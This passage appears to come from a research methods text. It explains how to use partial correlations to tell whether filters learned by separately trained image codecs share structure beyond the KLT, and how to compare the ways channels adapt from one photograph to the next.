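Suppose two filters each have a correlation of 0.9 with the same KLT pattern. If their correlation with each other is 0.81, their partial correlation controlling for that pattern is zero. Everything they share comes from the KLT, even though 0.81 is far above the chance level of 0.61. If their correlation with each other is 0.95, the partial correlation is 0.74, so they also depart from the KLT in similar ways. For example, both might have turned a wave that fills the patch into a short edge at the same place.

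When several KLT patterns have nearly equal variance, we should remove them all together. Otherwise, two codecs that both happened to learn diagonal filters rather than straight ones would seem to share something beyond the KLT.

Codecs could also share the way their filters change from one photograph to the next. Suppose a channel in codec A applies the filter $(3,1)$ to one photograph and $(2,2)$ to another, while the matching channel in codec B does the reverse. Both channels have the same average filter, $(2.5, 1.5)$, but they adapt in opposite directions. We can detect this by subtracting each channel's average filter from the filter it applies to each photograph, then correlating the remainders of matched channels across photographs. The KLT and the DCT apply the same filters to every photograph, so their remainders would be zero. If the remainders matched across seeds of the trained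 codecs, but not across untrained codecs or those trained on scrambled photographs, the trained codecs would share an operation that no fixed transform can perform.
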